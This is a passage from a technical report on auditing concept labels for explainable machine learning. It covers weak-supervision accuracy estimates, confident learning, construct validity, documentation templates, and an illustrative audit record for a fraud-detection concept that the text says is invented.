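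Soft labels take annotators considerably longer than hard labels, and whoever publishes them also needs to explain what the values mean. A value of 0.7 for "red wing" could mean that seven people in ten called the wing red, that one person was 70% sure, or that the wing is partly orange.

### Estimating accuracy without gold labels

If no expert is available, a researcher can compare several weak sources with one another. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) sets out the theory behind the labelling functions described earlier. In the simplest version, each function has a fixed chance of being right when it votes, and the functions' votes are independent once the true value is known. The method finds the accuracies that make the observed votes most probable.

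For three sources there is a direct solution, which Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, use to avoid a slow search. Code "present" as +1 and "absent" as −1, and let $\lambda_i$ be the label from source $i$. The product of two labels is +1 if the sources agree and −1 if they disagree. It is also +1 if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the average product therefore equals $a_1a_2$, where $a_i$ is twice the accuracy of source $i$ minus one. Three sources give three such equations, and solving them for the first source gives

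$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[\lambda_1\lambda_2]\;\mathbb{E}[\lambda_1\lambda_3]}{\mathbb{E}[\lambda_2\lambda_3]}}$$

Suppose the average products are 0.48 for sources 1 and 2, 0.32 for sources 1 and 3, and 0.24 for sources 2 and 3. (An average product of 0.48 means that two sources agree on 74% of examples.) Then $a_1$ is $\sqrt{0.48 \times 0.32/0.24}$, or 0.8, so the first source is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for the second source and 70% for the third. Nobody has to look at the examples to get these estimates, but the method assumes that the sources are better than guessing.

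If the second source copies the first, the average products become 1, 0.32 and 0.32, and the formula gives the first source an accuracy of 100%, although it is still right only 90% of the time. The third source's estimate falls from 70% to 66%, so the one source with independent information looks less accurate than it is. Exact copies are easy to spot, but two rules that use the same trigger, or two VLMs trained on similar pictures, can cause a milder version of the same error.

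A fourth source can reveal the copy. If it is independent and right 80% of the time, the estimate of the first source's accuracy is 90% using sources 1, 3 and 4, but 100% using any trio that includes the copy. Fu and colleagues take the mean or median of the estimates from all trios, but a large spread between those estimates is also a useful warning. If every source makes the same mistakes, comparing trios will not reveal them.

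The formula also assumes that a source is equally accurate on examples with and without the concept, which is rarely true for rare concepts. Suppose a concept occurs in 20% of payments, and three independent rules each find 40% of those payments and wrongly mark 2% of the rest. Each rule is right 86% of the time, but the formula gives 93%, because the rules often agree on "absent" even for payments that have the concept.

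Ratner and colleagues let users declare that two labelling functions are similar or that one corrects the other. Other methods, such as the one in *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (2019), infer such links from the functions' labels. But modelling the links does not always help. In *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models* (2021), Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski wrote 135 functions that label film reviews by one or two words, such as "worth" and "not worth", and used the true labels to find the strongest links. Modelling a few of these links hardly changed the final classifier, while modelling many lowered its AUC. Across this task and a similar one with biographies, AUC fell by up to 8 points.

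Rühling Cachay and colleagues suggest starting without any links and using a small set of gold labels to compare the alternatives. Chatterjee, Ramakrishnan and Sarawagi (2019), in *Data Programming using Continuous and Quality-Guided Labeling Functions*, found that the accuracy of existing methods for combining labels depended on starting values and training settings, so a method that works without gold labels is hard to trust until someone has checked its results against a few gold labels.

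*Confident learning*, a method by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), needs only one label source. It splits the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. It then averages the predicted probability of "present" over the examples labelled "present". The method flags an example labelled "absent" as a likely error if its predicted probability of "present" reaches that average. It checks examples labelled "present" in the same way, using the probability of "absent".

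This method works well when errors are random. For example, an annotator might label 1,000 cases, 200 of which have the concept, and flip 12% of the labels at random. A perfectly trained model then predicts "present" with a probability of 0.88 for cases with the concept and 0.12 for the rest. Among the cases given each label, the average predicted probability of that label is 0.61 for "present" and 0.85 for "absent", and the method flags all 120 wrong labels and no correct ones.

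The method flags none of the 120 wrong labels if they come from the rule in the earlier example, which marks a case whenever its trigger appears. The model learns to predict the trigger, so its predictions match the rule's labels exactly. The flagged labels are still useful for an expert to review, but a small number of flags does not show that the labels are accurate.

### Accurate labels that miss the concept

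All these measurements treat the concept's meaning as settled. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) distinguishes a *construct*, the abstract property someone wants to measure, from its *operationalisation*, the procedure used to measure it. *Construct validity* is how meaningful and useful the procedure's results are as measurements of the construct.

One of their examples is American health care programmes that give extra help to the patients with the greatest care needs. Many hospitals choose these patients by predicting their care costs. Even perfectly accurate cost records would understate the needs of patients with poor access to care, because these patients cost less than equally sick patients with good access. With one such model, only 18% of the patients chosen for extra help were Black, even though Black Americans have worse health on average.

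According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), random errors make a measurement unreliable, so repeating it gives different results, while systematic errors threaten its validity. A hand-written rule is perfectly reliable in this sense because it always gives the same payment the same label.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. Applied to "suspicious items", they lead to these questions:

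| Aspect | Question |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the marked baskets look suspicious to an analyst? |
| Content | Do the rules cover every kind of suspicious basket, and use only evidence about the basket? |
| Convergent | Do the labels agree with a well-tested measure of the same concept? |
| Discriminant | Do the labels follow something else, such as the time of day? |
| Predictive | Are the labels related to later events, such as disputed payments, as one would expect? |
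| Hypothesis | Do the labels support what fraud specialists already believe about suspicious baskets? |
| Consequential | What happens to customers when analysts act on the labels? |

A strong relationship between a concept label and the outcome can be a warning sign. In the ConceptDistil data, experts ticked "suspicious items" only slightly more often on fraudulent payments than on others. If another source's labels for this concept were far more common on fraudulent payments than on others, they would probably contain information about the outcome as well as the basket. The leakage and impurity measures described earlier test for related problems in a model's concept scores.

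A second label source can test convergent validity, but only if it has different weaknesses from the first. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and uses new arrests as the measure of reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with those of any other tool that uses arrests, even though some arrests are mistaken and many crimes lead to no arrest.

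If two sources disagree about a yes-or-no label, exactly one of them is wrong. CUB's species-wide labels and its annotations of individual photographs disagree in about 18% of cases, so their error rates must add up to at least 18%. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the error comes from each source. Saralajew and colleagues found errors in both. Some species-wide labels described parts that were out of view, and an annotator had described a bird's body and tail in a photograph that showed only its head.

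Noisy reference labels can still be useful for comparing two methods. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) uses CUB's labels to test whether a model annotates images better after seeing examples of the concept. It warns that the scores may not show the absolute quality of the annotations. But if the errors in the reference labels are random, they lower the accuracy of both methods without changing which is better.

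Matched examples test discriminant validity more directly. A researcher could copy a real payment and change only one thing, replacing an ordinary item with a suspicious one. The label should change. If she instead keeps the original items and only moves the payment from noon to midnight, the label should stay the same as the original's.

Researchers have done similar tests on images by hiding the part of a bird that a concept refers to. Saralajew and colleagues found that this barely changed the scores of a *concept embedding model*, a variant of the CBM that represents each concept by a vector. They also cite a study in which label-free CBMs kept 87% to 90% of a concept's score after the region showing it was removed. These studies tested trained models, but the same edited images could test a VLM that supplies labels. Hiding part of a picture can make it look unnatural, so researchers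 should also hide a part unrelated to the concept for comparison.

Expert review can explain the disagreements that the other checks uncover, as a radiologist's review did for x-ray reports in Jain and colleagues' study. For "suspicious items", an expert should say which label she prefers and why. If her reasons often concern the customer's history, the retailer has to decide whether that history is part of the concept. The review should also include some cases where the sources agree, because the label they agree on may still be wrong.

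### Templates for documenting labels

Later users need to know what these checks found. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes that every dataset come with written answers to a set of questions. Several of the questions apply directly to borrowed concept labels. They cover known errors, how the creators validated the labels, whether outside resources will stay the same, and which tasks the dataset is unsuitable for. Gebru and colleagues caution that a datasheet does not demonstrate construct validity, although it may reveal a lack of it.

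Later templates make some of these answers more specific. *Data Cards* (2022) has separate fields for suitable and unsuitable uses. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) records whether an expert, a non-expert or an AI model annotated the data, and whether that annotator had instructions and examples.

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) provides a template for describing explanation methods. It covers what a method can be applied to, how people interact with it, how usable its explanations are, how safe it is and how its developers validated it. The template has fields for assumptions, the data behind each explanation and sources of uncertainty, and Sokol and Flach recommend giving each revision a version number. Ramaswamy and colleagues ask developers of concept-based methods to complete the template and to add their own tests, such as explaining the same model with a second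 probe dataset.

*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes a similar card for metrics for judging explanations. One field is for describing how a method could score well without improving the property that the metric is meant to measure. This field is relevant to concept accuracy on CUB, because a model can score perfectly by recognising the species.

A description of what concept labels mean could also include, for comparison, the accuracy of a classifier trained only on those labels. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers only on the annotations of individual photographs, and the best one identified the species 37.5% of the time, while widely used concept models exceed 70%. Some of the difference may come from real visual detail that yes-or-no labels lose, so 37.5% is not a strict limit. But readers who know the figure will ask where the rest of the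 accuracy comes from.

Recent work on concepts has produced tests more often than templates. *Measuring What Matters*, for example, provides artificial datasets in which researchers can set the quality of the annotations, so they could try out an audit on data whose true error rate they know.

Error rates can vary greatly between the concepts in one dataset, as the audit of CelebA showed. A datasheet describes a whole dataset and a fact sheet describes a method, so neither fits a single concept label very well. A short record for each concept would give readers the error rate of its label.

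### A sample record for "suspicious items"

The following record is an illustration. The retailer and all the figures are invented, and the error rates are those from the sampling example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Meaning | An analyst who saw only the basket would want to investigate further. |
| Does not mean | The payment is fraudulent, or the fraud model relied on the basket. |
| Source and version | 14 basket rules, version 7, approved by two fraud specialists. |
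| Dates | Rules last changed on 3 August 2026. Payments from September 2026. Audit completed on 16 October 2026. |
| Population | 100,000 online payments that the fraud system sent to analysts. |
| Coverage | The rules mark 10,000 payments. No rule covers digital goods (6% of payments), so these are always unmarked. |
| Measured errors | Precision 80% (interval 74% to 85%), from 200 marked payments. Recall 64% (57% to 71%), using a further 800 unmarked payments. |
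| Errors by group | Precision 90% by day and 50% at night. |
| Disputed cases | A second expert reviewed the 200 marked payments and disagreed with the first on 30 (kappa 0.56). Most were gift cards bought by long-standing customers. |
| Unsupported uses | Explaining decisions on night-time payments or digital goods. Explaining payments that the system accepts or rejects automatically. Comparing months that used different rule versions. Acting against a customer on the basis of this label alone. |
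| New audit needed | After any change to the rules, the product range or the choice of payments sent to analysts. If the share of marked payments leaves the range of 8% to 12%. After six months in any case. |

The first two fields prevent some misunderstandings that error rates cannot. The definition excludes the customer's history, so a second expert who excuses a loyal customer's gift cards is applying a different concept. The choice of expert also affects the figures. If the second expert accepted 154 of the 200 marks, the measured precision would be 77% instead of 80%.

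The limit on the share of marked payments triggers a warning when the share crosses it, but the labeling errors can change while the share stays constant, as in the earlier example of a drifting rule. The record therefore also sets a date for the next audit.

At two minutes per payment, the first expert would need about 33 hours and the second about 7. That is a lot of time for one concept, but an expert who has opened a payment can judge several concepts at once. The experts can therefore use the same sample of unmarked payments for a list of concepts, adding marked payments for each rare one.

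Later audits can require fewer new expert judgements. The retailer can run a revised rule on the payments the experts have already judged, as long as the concept's meaning hasn't changed. If it has kept both versions of the rule, it can use the method Lamaakal describes to find every payment whose label changed, and have the experts review a sample of those. New payments still need new judgements, because the old sample may not represent them.

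Writing the record also takes time. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that datasheets add work, and expect people to complete them only if they fit into existing routines. They also warn that a datasheet may reveal confidential information. This is a serious concern for fraud rules, because a published list of products that no rule covers would help criminals. The retailer could keep the full record internal and publish only the definition and the overall error rates.

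Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest using a language model to draft the factual fields of their card and leaving the judgements to the authors. For a concept label, a program could fill in the rule version, dates and coverage, but someone who knows the work needs to describe the label's meaning, disputed cases and unsupported uses.

There is less evidence on whether people would read such records. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), a few experts from the car industry reviewed a classification of annotation errors. One called it a practical checklist for setting up annotation work, and others expected it to help with training new staff and with discussions between suppliers and customers. Their comments show that they found the classification useful, but not that it improved anyone's decisions. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites an analysis of many *model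 cards*, which are similar records for trained models. The sections on evaluation and limitations, which matter most for a concept label, were often missing or incomplete.

A fraud analyst with a queue of payments is unlikely to open an eleven-row table, but she might read one line beside the explanation, such as "Suspicious items: rule-based, right for 9 in 10 marks by day and 5 in 10 at night." If the explanation shows a model's prediction of the concept instead of the rule's label, the line should give the precision of the model's predictions, measured on the same gold labels. The full table would be mainly for people who maintain the rules or borrow the labels for another model.

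The retailer could test whether the line helps by giving two groups of analysts the same payments and explanations, some with a wrong "suspicious items" label, and showing the line to only one group. If the line helps, that group should reject more of the wrong labels, especially at night, without rejecting many more of the correct ones.
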